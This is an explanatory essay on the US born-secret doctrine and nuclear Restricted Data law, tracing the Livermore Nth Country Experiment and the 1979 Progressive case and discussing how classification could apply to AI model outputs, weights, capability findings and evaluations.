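# The born-secret doctrine and the classification of privately generated AI knowledge

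## How American law makes information secret

The born-secret doctrine is a reading of the US Atomic Energy Act under which certain information about nuclear weapons and nuclear materials is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even if that person doesn't work for the government and has never seen a government document. For decades, only physicists, journalists and a few uranium companies had reason to worry about the doctrine. AI developers may now have to worry too, because if a company's AI model produces a weapons secret that nobody gave it, the doctrine raises the question of whether the company or the government controls that knowledge.

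American law has two systems for keeping information secret, and the subject determines which one applies. Presidents set up ordinary classification by executive order, and it covers most of what the government keeps secret, including its work on code-breaking and biological weapons. Under this system, information is open until an official classifies it. Congress set up the other system by statute in 1946 for nuclear information alone, which the law calls "Restricted Data". This information is secret from the start and remains so until an official releases it.

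### Ordinary classification

The current rules for ordinary classification are in Executive Order 13526, the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), which Barack Obama signed in December 2009. The order was still in force in August 2026, when the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the National Archives office that supervises classification, described it in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) as the source of the rules.

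Under the order, an official can make information secret only when four conditions are met. The official must have written authority to classify. The US government must own or control the information, or have produced it or had it produced. The information must fall under one of eight subjects, among them cryptology, weapons of mass destruction, the capabilities and vulnerabilities of systems, and scientific or technological matters that relate to national security. Finally, the official must judge that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and be able to identify or describe the damage. An official who has significant doubt about the need for secrecy must leave the information unclassified, although the order gives nobody a right to enforce that rule in court.

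For an AI company, the condition that matters most is the one about government ownership, production or control. It appears twice in the order, since even the definition of "information" covers only knowledge with such a tie to the government. Suppose that a company, with its own money and staff, finds that its model can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. No official can classify that finding under the order while the government has no hold on it, however alarming it is. If the company makes the same discovery under a federal contract, or in tests it runs for an agency, the finding probably counts as information produced for the government. The cases in between are uncertain, because the order does not define "control". (Does an agency control test results that a company has merely shown it?)

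One provision of the order comes fairly close to automatic secrecy. If a contractor, licensee or grantee without authority to classify produces information that seems to need classification, they must protect it at once and send it to the right agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. But this rule binds only people who already have a formal relationship with the government, and the order's own penalties, such as dismissal or loss of access, apply to much the same people.

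Officials also may not classify basic scientific research information "not clearly related to the national security". This limit doesn't protect research that is clearly related, as work in fields like cryptology often is. Ordinary secrets also have an end date, normally ten years away and at most 25, with exceptions for human sources and for key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.

### Restricted Data

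The Atomic Energy Act overrides Executive Order 13526 wherever the two conflict, and the Act's controls on information all depend on its definition of Restricted Data. The term covers "all data" on how to design, make or use atomic weapons, how to produce "special nuclear material" (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and how to get energy from that material. The only exception is data that the government has declassified or moved into another category. Information can meet the definition even if no official has decided to classify it, the government does not own it, and its disclosure is unlikely to cause damage.

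Private scientists kept the first American nuclear secrets. In 1939 and 1940, physicists at American universities, Leo Szilard of Columbia among the first, tried to persuade their colleagues to withhold papers on nuclear fission so that Germany could not use them. According to Arvin Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, an admiral suggested at a government committee meeting in April 1940 that the scientists impose whatever censorship they felt necessary, since the government would do nothing. The scientists withheld several findings, including a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of.

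After the war Congress took such decisions away from the scientists. Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of the atomic energy bill, in December 1945, would have left basic nuclear science free and controlled only the related technical information. Legislators found it very hard to separate the two. Early in 1946 news broke of Soviet espionage aimed at atomic information, and many in Congress already doubted that the Espionage Act of 1917 was strong enough. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, as passed, dropped the distinction and covered "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to produce power.

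Congress rewrote the Act in 1954, largely so that private industry could build nuclear power stations and friendly countries could share in the technology. The definition hardly changed. Congress added the word "design" and replaced "fissionable material" with "special nuclear material" and "power" with "energy".

The larger change in 1954 concerned the way out of the category. Under the 1946 Act the Atomic Energy Commission, the five-member civilian body that ran the nuclear programme, could release data only if publication would not adversely affect "the common defense and security". Quist's companion chapter, *Declassifying Classified Information*, describes that standard as very rigorous and notes that all five commissioners had to approve, so relatively little came out. The present test, in the U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data*, is whether publication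 would pose "undue risk", which leaves room to weigh a small danger against a large benefit. The Commission must also keep its secrets under continuous review. (The statute still speaks of the Commission, but Congress abolished that body in 1974, and the Department of Energy, or DOE, now holds these powers.)

DOE and the Defense Department can also jointly move information about the military use of nuclear weapons from Restricted Data into "Formerly Restricted Data", which is still classified despite its name. A similar route exists for intelligence about foreign nuclear programmes. Restricted Data never expires. Under DOE's rule for running the system, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) in the Code of Federal Regulations, a leak does not declassify it, although officials will consider declassification if a disclosure is sufficiently authoritative.

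Access to Restricted Data requires a security clearance. The 1946 Act required a Federal Bureau of Investigation investigation, and a finding that access would not endanger the common defence, before people working under the Commission's contracts and licences could have access. DOE's full clearance is called "Q", and a more limited one, which dates from the 1954 reforms, is called "L". Quist points out that an outsider without a clearance could originate Restricted Data and then have no right to possess it.

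### Offences and injunctions

The U.S. Code defines the main crimes in *Communication of Restricted Data*, *Receipt of Restricted Data*, and a section on disclosure by insiders. These sections differ a good deal in whom they cover and what intent they require.

| Act | Who can commit it | Required state of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicating Restricted Data | Anyone who holds it, lawfully or not | Intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Life in prison, or a shorter term, a $100,000 fine or both |
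| Communicating Restricted Data | Anyone who holds it, lawfully or not | Reason to believe that it will be used for either of those ends | Ten years in prison, a $50,000 fine or both |
| Acquiring Restricted Data | Anyone | Intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Life in prison, or a shorter term, a $100,000 fine or both |
| Disclosing it to an unauthorised person | Present and former federal staff, contractors, licensees and their employees, and anyone who conspires to communicate or receive it | Knowledge, or reason to believe, that it is Restricted Data and that the recipient lacks authority | $12,500 fine |

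In Quist's summary, the Act lets a private person generate Restricted Data but prohibits passing it to anyone unauthorised. The criminal provisions are narrower. A private person with no government connection who publishes a bomb secret out of curiosity, or to make a political point, has no intent to injure anyone, so the only serious charge left is the one that requires "reason to believe" that the data *will* be used against the United States or for a foreign nation's advantage. Anyone who posts a design on the internet knows that foreign governments can read it. Prosecutors and judges must decide whether that knowledge is enough, because the wording does not settle it.

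The insider offence has no such requirement. It covers a contractor "of an agency of the United States", which can be any agency, and on its face it applies even if the contractor did not learn the data through the contract. A company that sells a chatbot subscription to a federal department could arguably be covered. The penalty is only a fine.

The 1946 Act allowed the death penalty in the most serious cases and required the Attorney General's express direction for any prosecution. Congress removed the death penalty in 1969 and, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Violation of specific sections*, dropped the requirement for the Attorney General's direction in 1990.

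Prosecution comes after the secret is out, so an injunction is more useful to the government. Under the U.S. Code's *Injunction proceedings*, if DOE judges that someone has violated or is about to violate the Act, or any regulation or order under it, the Attorney General can ask a court to forbid the conduct. A court order that forbids speech before it is published is called a prior restraint. Quist counts one case in which the government went to court over Restricted Data against an uncooperative private party, the 1979 suit against *The Progressive* magazine.

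DOE's 2018 rule applies by its terms to any person who generates information that might be Restricted Data, and it requires DOE review of anything that might contain such data before public release. It makes no exception for good intentions. Because the injunction provision mentions regulations, the government could, on paper, seek an injunction against a publisher for skipping the review, without showing the intent or "reason to believe" that a criminal charge requires. A court might well refuse to read the rule so broadly because of how that would restrict free speech.

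### How "all data" became "born secret"

"Born secret" and "born classified" describe the result of taking "all data" in the Act's definition literally, though neither term appears in the Act. The definition sets no limit on who produced the data or how. Officials can remove data from the Restricted Data category and return data they had moved to another secret category, but the Act gives them no procedure for adding open information or a new fact. A new fact about bomb design must therefore be Restricted Data from the moment someone first works it out. Quist concludes that the government can declassify Restricted Data but has no power to determine that information belongs in the category. According to Quist, the rationale is that a new discovery might matter so much to national security that it must be controlled immediately, without waiting for an official to notice it.

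Congress probably did not intend this. The special legal category grew from a belief that the bomb was a threat unlike any other, as D'Agostino (2021) explained in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whose book *Restricted Data* is a history of American nuclear secrecy, writes in a passage quoted by Physics World that the statute "was open to the interpretation" that nuclear weapons information is born secret, whoever produces it. He finds that the drafters seem not to have foreseen that reading.

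The 1946 Act partly supports Wellerstein. Congress knew that private people might invent things in this field. It banned private manufacture of atomic weapons but specified that the ban did not prohibit research on them. It also required anyone who made an invention useful for such weapons to send the Commission a full description within 60 days, unless a patent application already contained one, and it offered compensation or awards in return. These provisions treat the private inventor as someone with a patent to give up. The Act has no procedure for telling such a person that the contents of their own notebook are now a state secret, and the drafters would probably have included one if they had foreseen how much "all data" would cover.

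In practice the government mostly relied on requests. In March 1950 the Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. Bethe had worked on the wartime bomb project, so this was not a pure case of private knowledge. A better example came in the 1960s, when the Commission asked four companies to stop their private research on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. All four complied, although they also had access to secret information under government permits. By 1980 the House Committee on Government Operations had printed Richard Hewlett's official history of the "born-classified" concept in a report on Restricted Data, invention secrecy and public cryptography.

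DOE's present rule is milder than the literal reading. New information that fits the definition is *presumed* to be Restricted Data until the director of DOE's Office of Classification decides. The director can confirm that it is Restricted Data only if its release would pose undue risk, and must not do so if there is significant doubt. The director must consider whether the information is already so widely known that secrecy would discredit the classification system, whether release would help a terrorist or a foreign weapons programme, and how it would benefit the public. The rule's starting presumptions are that mathematics, physics, biology and other basic science are generally open, and that detailed designs of nuclear explosives are generally secret. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can make the decision for information that a private party generates without a government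 contract, and they must do so in writing.

Quist, looking at an earlier version of the rule, doubted that the Act allows officials this much discretion. If the statute alone makes the information secret, the Secretary can decide only whether to release it. The disagreement affects when a private discovery becomes secret. Under the literal reading, it is already secret during the weeks or months before the Secretary signs anything, whereas the rule's private-information procedure suggests that it becomes secret when the Secretary signs.

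The rule could also end more easily than the statute. The Department of Energy's *Zero Based Regulating* (2026), published in May, provided for the classification rule to expire five years after 13 July 2026 unless the Secretary extends it. DOE was to withdraw the measure if it drew significant adverse comments. If the rule lapsed, the duty to submit writing for review would end, as would the presumption in favour of basic science and the requirement of the Secretary's signature, but the statute would still contain the words "all data".

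### Classification by compilation

Both systems let officials treat a collection of individually unclassified items as secret, which is called classification by compilation. Executive Order 13526 permits this when the items together reveal an association or relationship that no single item reveals and that meets the usual standards for classification. The government-control condition still applies, so an official could not classify a private archive of newspaper cuttings this way.

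Under DOE's rule, open facts can together become secret in two ways. In "association", two or more facts combine into a secret statement. For example, one open report might give a component's purpose and another its material, where the link between the two is sensitive. In "compilation", a large number of similar items gains enough value from its "selection, arrangement, or completeness" to deserve protection. A classification officer can apply existing guidance to such a collection, and if no guidance covers it, the director of the Office of Classification decides. Both ideas bear on language models, which learn from huge quantities of mostly public text and are good at combining information in these ways.

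### Output, weights, findings and tests

"Classifying AI" could mean classifying any of four things, which the law treats differently. DOE's rule separates information (facts or knowledge) from "matter" (the document, file or object that holds it). Matter is classified when it "contains or reveals" classified information.

On the born-secret reading, a model's output, whether text, code or a drawing, is Restricted Data as soon as it appears if it states a true and still secret fact about nuclear bomb design, even if neither the user nor the AI company can tell. A comparable output about a pathogen or a cipher is not classified unless the government has some ownership or control of it and an official decides to classify it.

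A model's weights are the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Nobody can read a weapons design directly from them, so it is hard to say whether a file of weights "contains or reveals" a secret that comes out only when someone runs the model and asks. Classifying the weights would also have much larger consequences than classifying one answer, because it would restrict the whole product, including all its harmless uses. For an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, classification would come too late to control the copies people already have.

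A finding is a statement about the model, such as "it can guide a novice through this step" or "its safeguards fail on this kind of question". It need not contain any weapons information. Ordinary classification suits findings better than the Atomic Energy Act does, because the executive order lists the capabilities and vulnerabilities of systems among its subjects. But because of the government-control condition, it also matters who ran the test and for whom.

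The test is the set of questions, reference answers and pass marks that evaluators use. If the government writes it, the control condition is easy to meet, and there are obvious reasons for secrecy, since readers could infer from the questions which facts the government thinks a bomb-builder lacks. In June 2026 the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* ordered a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and for setting the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The government can classify a test without classifying the model. For example, an agency can ask a public chatbot secret questions, keep its answers secret, and still let the company publish the score.

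## The Livermore bomb-design experiment, 1964 to 1967

In May 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons for the Atomic Energy Commission, asked two young physicists to design an atomic bomb using only public sources. This was probably the first time the US government tested whether people with no weapons knowledge could work out a nuclear secret for themselves. Four countries had the bomb by then, and President Kennedy had warned the year before that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers in the 1970s. Officials called this the "Nth country problem", and the laboratory named its test the Nth Country Experiment.

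Most of what the public knows about the experiment comes from two heavily redacted laboratory reports and from interviews two of the physicists gave to journalists in 2003. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains and publishes government records, has posted both reports and summarised the interviews.

### The physicists and the rules

*Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) contains the rules given to the participants at the start. The experiment was meant to find out whether "a few well trained people" could design a credible nuclear explosive with modest effort and no contact with classified information. The explosion had to be "militarily significant". The laboratory didn't set a numerical threshold for that, and asked the physicists to imagine a small nation that wanted a few weapons to gain influence in foreign relations.

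David Dobson and David Pipkorn started first, working half-time. Both had just finished doctorates, Dobson in experimental atomic physics at Berkeley and Pipkorn in solid-state physics at Illinois. Robert Selden, an Army officer with a new doctorate on liquid helium, joined full-time in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. None of them had worked on weapons, and Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics. Selden recalled cramming the subject before his interview at the laboratory and finding it strange that the interviewer didn't mind how little he knew.

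All three physicists held Q clearances, but the laboratory did not intend them to read anything secret. W. J. Frank, the weapons designer who coordinated the project, explained that the Atomic Energy Act would cover whatever they designed, so they needed clearances to hold what they were about to write. His briefing is transcribed in *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969). Under the experiment's rules, the physicists therefore had to classify their own notebooks, along with any "elaboration or deduction" they drew from unclassified material.

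This was a routine administrative use of the born-secret reading, a decade before any court had to consider it. It isn't a pure case, because the physicists worked at a government laboratory and officials could probably also have classified their notebooks under the ordinary system. But Frank cited the Act, and because the physicists had clearances, they avoided the problem Quist describes, of having no right to possess their own work.

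The participants could use any unclassified literature they found. They could also request calculations and experiments, but they had to do so in writing, through a single contact, and state the problem and the result they wanted. Laboratory staff did the work using only techniques from the open literature and sent back a written answer. If a request rested on a mistake, the staff answered it as written and did not point out the mistake. The laboratory banned conversation about the project because even a bomb designer's facial expression could have given away an answer.

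The isolation was imperfect, and the physicists kept a candid log of the lapses. Selden once heard a colleague next door start drawing on a blackboard and say the word "detonation", and he left the room. The colleague later told him that listening would probably have disqualified him. A secretary once rushed to collect notices for a seminar that had been sent out before they were declassified, and the physicists concluded that its subject must matter to the laboratory. They noted that none of these remarks would have been a leak coming from someone who knew nothing about weapons.

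### How long it took, and whether it worked

The physicists had a first complete design by December 1965 and submitted their final report a year later. They spent about three person-years on the project, almost half of it writing up the work. In April 1967 the laboratory gave them the results of a hypothetical test of the device, and the committee baked a cake with "Welcome to the Club" on it.

Three person-years is a rough measure of the difficulty, because some conditions of the experiment slowed the work and others sped it up. The physicists worked in isolation, lost time over the wording of requests, and put off some questions to avoid looking foolish. They also chose the harder of the two known types of bomb, partly because it was a more interesting problem, and said they could have finished the easier type much sooner. Two laboratory physicists who reviewed the design, F. S. Eby and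 L. S. Germain, remarked that a real government might have cared more about quick results. But the participants had the laboratory's computers and expert staff to run their calculations, and they were unusually able. When an audience asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

In the 2003 interviews, Dobson recalled that Frank took the pair aside after their last briefing at Livermore and told them the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. According to the interviews, they had not known until then whether the design would work. This is hard to reconcile with the laboratory's own reports, according to which the physicists received test results before they gave the final version of their briefing, so the anecdote is weak evidence.

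Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, doubted that anyone had shown the design to be a success. He cited the surviving fragments of Eby and Germain's sceptical critique. The laboratory's calculations disagreed with two of the physicists' figures, and the reviewers thought confidence in the expected yield was unjustified. Wellerstein guessed that the bomb would have yielded a few kilotons at most, and called it unwarranted, if not misleading, to cite the experiment as proof that nuclear weapons are easy to design.

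Records that the National Security Archive published in 2025 weaken part of that argument, because they show that the laboratory judged the design a success. In 1968 Frank told cleared audiences that the experiment had succeeded, and a State Department official who had heard a briefing wrote that the physicists had achieved "a workable nuclear weapons design". The size of the explosion the laboratory expected is still secret, so a reader cannot tell whether "success" meant a result close to the physicists' prediction or just a bomb that would have gone off.

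### What became secret

Frank told his audiences they could repeat outside the room that the experiment had used only unclassified sources and that it had succeeded. Almost any further detail was Secret-Restricted Data. Someone joked that the briefing should be classified "Unclassified-Restricted Data".

Dobson and Selden toured Washington and the weapons laboratories with this briefing, delivered in the style of a television news programme. Their listeners included the Central Intelligence Agency and the State Department, where attendees needed a clearance for weapons design information. Although the two men had written secret documents, Frank asked audiences not to reveal or imply anything classified in their questions, because the laboratory wanted to keep the pair in their "unclassified" state. Staff did not discuss the design openly with them until September 1968. Selden then joined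 the laboratory's fission design group, and Dobson left to teach physics.

The government has released little since. *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (Burr, 2003) recounts that the Energy Department partly declassified the summary report in 1995, after the National Security Archive requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. Reviewers removed most of the design sections, most of the critique and the findings on whether the design was practicable. In the preface, Frank offers to summarise the conclusions in two statements, but both are blank. Most pages of the 1969 report are also blank. The Archive appealed against the cuts to that report, arguing that the department may have withheld material it had already released in the summary report. The physicists' full report is still unavailable to the public. In correspondence posted by MuckRock, a website for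 public-records requests, the National Nuclear Security Administration told a requester that it had found the document but that a declassification review would take "quite a long time".

The reviewers also removed the bibliography, which was four pages long according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026). Every item on it was unclassified. But libraries hold so much physics that a list of the publications three successful bomb designers used would save the next group much of the work. Such a list is close to a compilation under DOE's present rule.

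The physicists' success produced a new bomb design, which was Restricted Data under the Act even though every source was public. The laboratory's evaluation then made the secret more valuable, because a design by three outsiders is only a guess until a weapons laboratory says which parts are right. The government therefore could not publish the design or the evidence that it was good, and the public has had to take the laboratory's word for the result.

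Officials had faced the second half of this problem in 1946. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how nine University of Pennsylvania scientists, who had worked on radar during the war but not on the bomb, wrote a book about atomic energy from published sources. One chapter described a method of bomb design that was still secret. The scientists sent the manuscript to the War Department, which passed it to Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Bradbury warned that the government could hardly request precise deletions without revealing the secret, and he urged it not to comment. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, insisted that the section be removed, and the scientists agreed. The Atomic Energy Commission later tried to trace the 30 or 40 draft copies already in circulation.

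Bradbury's advice was sensible for a stranger's manuscript, and Wellerstein finds that officials mostly followed it during the Cold War. But it was no use at Livermore, because the laboratory had set the design problem itself and could learn from the experiment only by evaluating the results.

### The Phillips paper

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, repeated the exercise without a government sponsor. He wrote a paper on how to design a crude plutonium bomb, using declassified documents, textbooks and phone calls to companies. He wanted to show that secrecy offered little protection and that governments should guard plutonium more closely. His adviser, the physicist Freeman Dyson, had promised to give him no classified information. Dyson gave the paper an A but thought the sketch of the bomb was too rough for anyone to tell whether it would explode.

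Accounts differ on what happened next. Zhang and Henderson write in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the government classified the paper and made it illegal to distribute under the Atomic Energy Act. Time magazine also reported that the federal government had to classify it, and that Pakistani agents tried to kidnap Phillips. Neither account names an official, gives a date or cites an order for the classification. Lange, in *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, a history column in Princeton's alumni magazine, mentions no classification. Lange writes that Dyson and Phillips took the story to the press themselves, and that Phillips politely refused when the French and the Pakistanis asked for a copy.

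The better-supported account is that nobody formally classified the paper. Dyson took it out of circulation himself, and Wellerstein writes that Phillips and the other students who designed bombs on paper in the 1970s all agreed to censor themselves. The confusion is understandable because, under the born-secret legal theory, any correct and still secret design information in the paper was Restricted Data as soon as Phillips typed it, even without a government decision to classify his work.

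### Materials, manufacture and testing

Frank acknowledged that the experiment left out the first big technical problem for any would-be nuclear power, which is producing the plutonium or enriched uranium. It also left out manufacture, since the rules required the physicists to assume that any material could be made into any shape. According to an appendix to the summary report, a reactor and its processing plants would cost about $60 million in 1960s money, and running them would take several hundred staff and about $10 million a year, not counting the weapons factory.

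Nobody tested the design with a nuclear explosion, but Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden believed it was credible without one. Wellerstein thinks this confidence is the hardest thing for a newcomer to acquire, since American and Soviet designers got theirs from a long history of nuclear tests. Frank told audiences that stolen blueprints would convey some basic facts, but that most technical people thought understanding was much harder to transfer.

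The experiment therefore measured how far secrecy about design holds back a capable group, a narrower question than whether that group could get a bomb. Tests that look only at what an AI model writes, such as the National Nuclear Security Administration's later nuclear tests of Anthropic's model Claude, have the same limit, because a correct answer may be legally secret without giving the reader any plutonium.

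## United States v. The Progressive, 1979

For more than thirty years after Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, the born-secret reading never came before a judge, because the private authors officials approached agreed to cut or withhold their work. In March 1979 *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, refused to cut an article about the hydrogen bomb, and the government sued. The main source for what followed is Judge Robert Warren's opinion stopping publication, *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979). No other court has explained how the Act's secrecy rules apply to a publisher.

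### The article and the restraining order

*The Progressive* had a circulation of about 40,000 and often ran articles against the nuclear arms race. In 1978 its editor, Erwin Knoll, and managing editor, Samuel Day, asked the freelance writer Howard Morland to write about nuclear secrecy. Morland had been an air force officer, a commercial pilot and a carpenter, and had taken only a few science courses at university. He had no security clearance. *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981) describes how he spent six months reading the Congressional Record, touring weapons factories and museums, interviewing Energy Department officials and questioning scientists.

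DeVolpi and colleagues, four scientists at Argonne National Laboratory, wrote about the case as participants. Two of them had answered Morland's questions, and all four reviewed his draft and later gave evidence against the injunction. Their first reaction to the draft was mixed. It contained ideas that were new to them, though they thought any competent physicist who worked on the problem would reach them. It also had serious technical errors and none of the numbers a builder would need, and they could not tell how closely it matched a real weapon. Most of them saw no harm in printing it. One, George Stanford, worried that it would take away some of the hydrogen bomb's mystique and so tempt a government into research it would not otherwise have started. Day answered that the article was meant to remove that mystique, because its real effect was to keep the American public out of the debate.

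DOE first got the article from George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A graduate student with a review copy had given it to Rathjens, who urged the magazine not to print it and handed it to DOE when the editors refused. The editors also sent DOE a copy, on 27 February according to the court's findings, and asked the department to verify its technical accuracy. That was a difficult request for DOE to meet, because the government had kept its own evaluation of the Livermore design secret.

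DOE's director of classification and its assistant secretary for defence programmes, Duane Sewell, decided that a significant portion of the article was Restricted Data. DOE's general counsel telephoned the editors on 1 March and asked them not to publish. Sewell met them the next day, warned that publication would violate the Act, and offered to help them rewrite the secret passages so that the rest could appear. On 7 March the magazine's lawyer replied that it would publish unless the government promptly obtained a restraining order.

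The government sued on 8 March, and Warren issued a temporary order the following day. On 10 March the Secretary of Energy, James Schlesinger, telephoned editors at four big newspapers, partly to stop the article from appearing elsewhere. One editor asked whether he was acting because of the precedent or because of the article itself. Schlesinger said both, and that either reason would be enough.

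Warren was reluctant to rule. At the hearing on 26 March he offered the parties a panel of five mediators with security clearances (two weapons scientists, two people from the media, and a lawyer or retired judge), who would have ten days to work on the disputed passages. The idea of a settlement came from the Federation of American Scientists, which warned that similar conflicts would arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. Warren gave the parties until two o'clock that afternoon to agree. They did not, and he issued a preliminary injunction, an order meant to last until the case is decided. He believed it was the first of its kind against a publication in American history.

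### Prior restraint and the Pentagon Papers test

To get a preliminary injunction, the government had to show that it would probably win the case and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm before it was decided. Warren also had to weigh the public interest and the possible harm to each side. Because the order would be a prior restraint, the government had to overcome a heavy presumption that it was unconstitutional.

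The Supreme Court had recognised a narrow exception for national security in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), giving the sailing dates of troopships in wartime as one example. In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to use that exception to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The government lost six to three. Under Justice Potter Stewart's test, a court may stop publication only if disclosure will "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people.

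Warren gave three reasons for treating Morland's article differently from the Pentagon Papers. The Papers described events at least three years old. The government had offered no convincing reason why publishing them would harm national security, beyond causing some embarrassment. And in 1971 it had no specific statute to rely on, whereas the Atomic Energy Act forbids communicating Restricted Data and lets courts issue injunctions against it. Warren compared publishing the technical passages to publishing troop movements in wartime, since a nuclear war could begin without warning.

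Warren's evidence of harm was thinner than Stewart's test from the Pentagon Papers case seems to require. Warren accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide and that only a country with a large, sophisticated industry could use it. He thought it might help a medium-sized nation avoid unproductive approaches and develop a hydrogen bomb sooner. His formal findings, however, treated this possibility as certain, stating that publication "will" cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage by speeding up other countries' programmes. He also left out the word "surely" when he restated Stewart's test.

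Warren justified the injunction by comparing the two mistakes he might make. Wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct the error. Wrongly allowing publication might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation", which would be irreversible. This argument is powerful, but it leaves out how likely each mistake is. A judge who reasons this way could stop almost any publication that an official linked to a large enough catastrophe, even if the link was weak.

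### Concepts not previously disclosed together

The magazine's main defence was that the article contained only what a diligent reader could find in public sources. The government replied that Morland had included a core of information that nobody had ever published. It also argued that public facts could become secret when someone selected and combined them, so the danger lay in explaining certain concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". DOE's present rule contains much the same idea under the names "association" and "compilation".

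James Goodale, a lawyer and executive at the New York Times Company, attacked this second argument three days before the ruling. Goodale (1979), in *‘Born Classified’*, pointed out that every invention is a new combination of known facts. If combining known facts is enough to make the result classified, any new idea about nuclear weapons becomes government property as soon as someone has it. Goodale thought the same theory would have let the government stop John Aristotle Phillips's paper at Princeton. In a brief that Goodale quotes, the government's lawyers accepted that the theory covered new ideas. They argued that Morland's "original work product" would still be Restricted Data, because Congress had wanted such information "classified at birth".

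Warren was sympathetic to the argument about combination. Even where the facts were public, he wrote, an author needed expertise to pick out the relevant ones, ask the right questions and make the right guesses. He mentioned the physicist G. I. Taylor, who worked out the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. The example can also be used against him, since a foreign government could employ a physicist with similar skill.

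However, Warren found that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb's operation that were not public, so he did not have to decide whether a combination of purely public facts can be secret. In June, he explained that the public literature available in March had covered possibly two of the three key concepts, but not the third. The case is therefore better authority for stopping an author who works out something new than one who only collects and arranges what others have printed.

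Warren quoted the Act's definition of Restricted Data, held that the relevant provisions were neither too vague nor too broad, and applied them to Morland. That result makes sense only if the Act covers a private person's own work, but Warren never used the phrases "born secret" or "classified at birth" and did not discuss the objections to reading the Act that way. He also held that the likely harm would have justified an injunction without any statute, so the outcome did not depend on the born-secret reading.

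### "Reason to believe"

The charge that mattered required "reason to believe" that the data would be used to harm the United States or help another country. Knoll swore that he was "totally convinced" that publication would benefit the country by showing that its security did not depend on secrecy. Warren quoted this statement and still found that the defendants had reason to believe the opposite. He must have meant that the editors had grounds for the belief, whether or not they held it.

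Warren did not say what those grounds were. DOE had told the editors twice, on 1 and 2 March, that the article would give an advantage to other nations, and a court could reasonably treat such a warning as notice. But Warren did not expressly rely on the warnings. Right after stating his conclusion, he turned to the fact that not all the data was publicly available. Zhang and Henderson think he simply assumed the state of mind once the government had proved that the information could do harm. Their reading seems right, and it makes the requirement nearly redundant, because publishers of dangerous material would always satisfy it.

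Warren also changed the statutory test slightly. The test is whether the *data* "will be utilized" to cause injury or secure an advantage, which suggests that somebody must be expected to use it. He asked instead whether *publication* would injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage. That is easier to prove, since a country may gain an advantage from knowing a design even if it never builds the weapon.

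Another dispute was whether "communicate" included publishing. The Act punishes anyone who "communicates, transmits, or discloses" Restricted Data and does not mention publishing. Goodale noted that the Espionage Act, which has similar wording, uses "publish" in some sections and "communicate" in others, and that the trial judge in the Pentagon Papers case had therefore held that "communicate" did not cover newspapers. Justice William Douglas agreed with that judge. Goodale suspected that the drafters of the Atomic Energy Act had copied the earlier law, although he had not researched its legislative history. Warren addressed the point in one sentence, saying he was convinced that the terms included publishing in a magazine.

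### Bethe and Kidder

Warren had no independent technical adviser. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) suggested a panel of experts, but he thought it would only add to the conflicting opinions. He cited Hans Bethe, the physicist whose *Scientific American* article the Atomic Energy Commission had cut in 1950, on the crucial question of what was public. Bethe swore that the concepts in Morland's manuscript did not appear in the public literature, and that he did not believe scientists outside government weapons programmes knew them.

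Ray Kidder, a weapons designer at Livermore who gave evidence for the magazine, suspected that Bethe had not seen all the relevant material. The two men argued the question by letter from April to July 1979. Nobody gave the letters to the court, and outsiders did not know of them until Kidder told Morland in 1999. *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence* (Morland, 2002) reproduces all ten. Three were secret when written, and Bethe could receive such letters only when he visited places with a facility for classified mail, because his university had none.

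Kidder argued that there was no secret left to protect. In 1976 a Soviet physicist had openly described one of the key principles in the context of fusion energy research, and two American magazines had reported the talk, one noting that the subject was classified in the United States. In 1977 Livermore's classification officer had told DOE that German scientists knew the principle too. Kidder asked Bethe to imagine the team that a foreign government would set up if it seriously wanted a hydrogen bomb. Such a team would search the literature systematically and compare the articles, and he saw no chance that it would miss the secret. The government could not say that the secret was vital and also assume that foreign states would search for it haphazardly.

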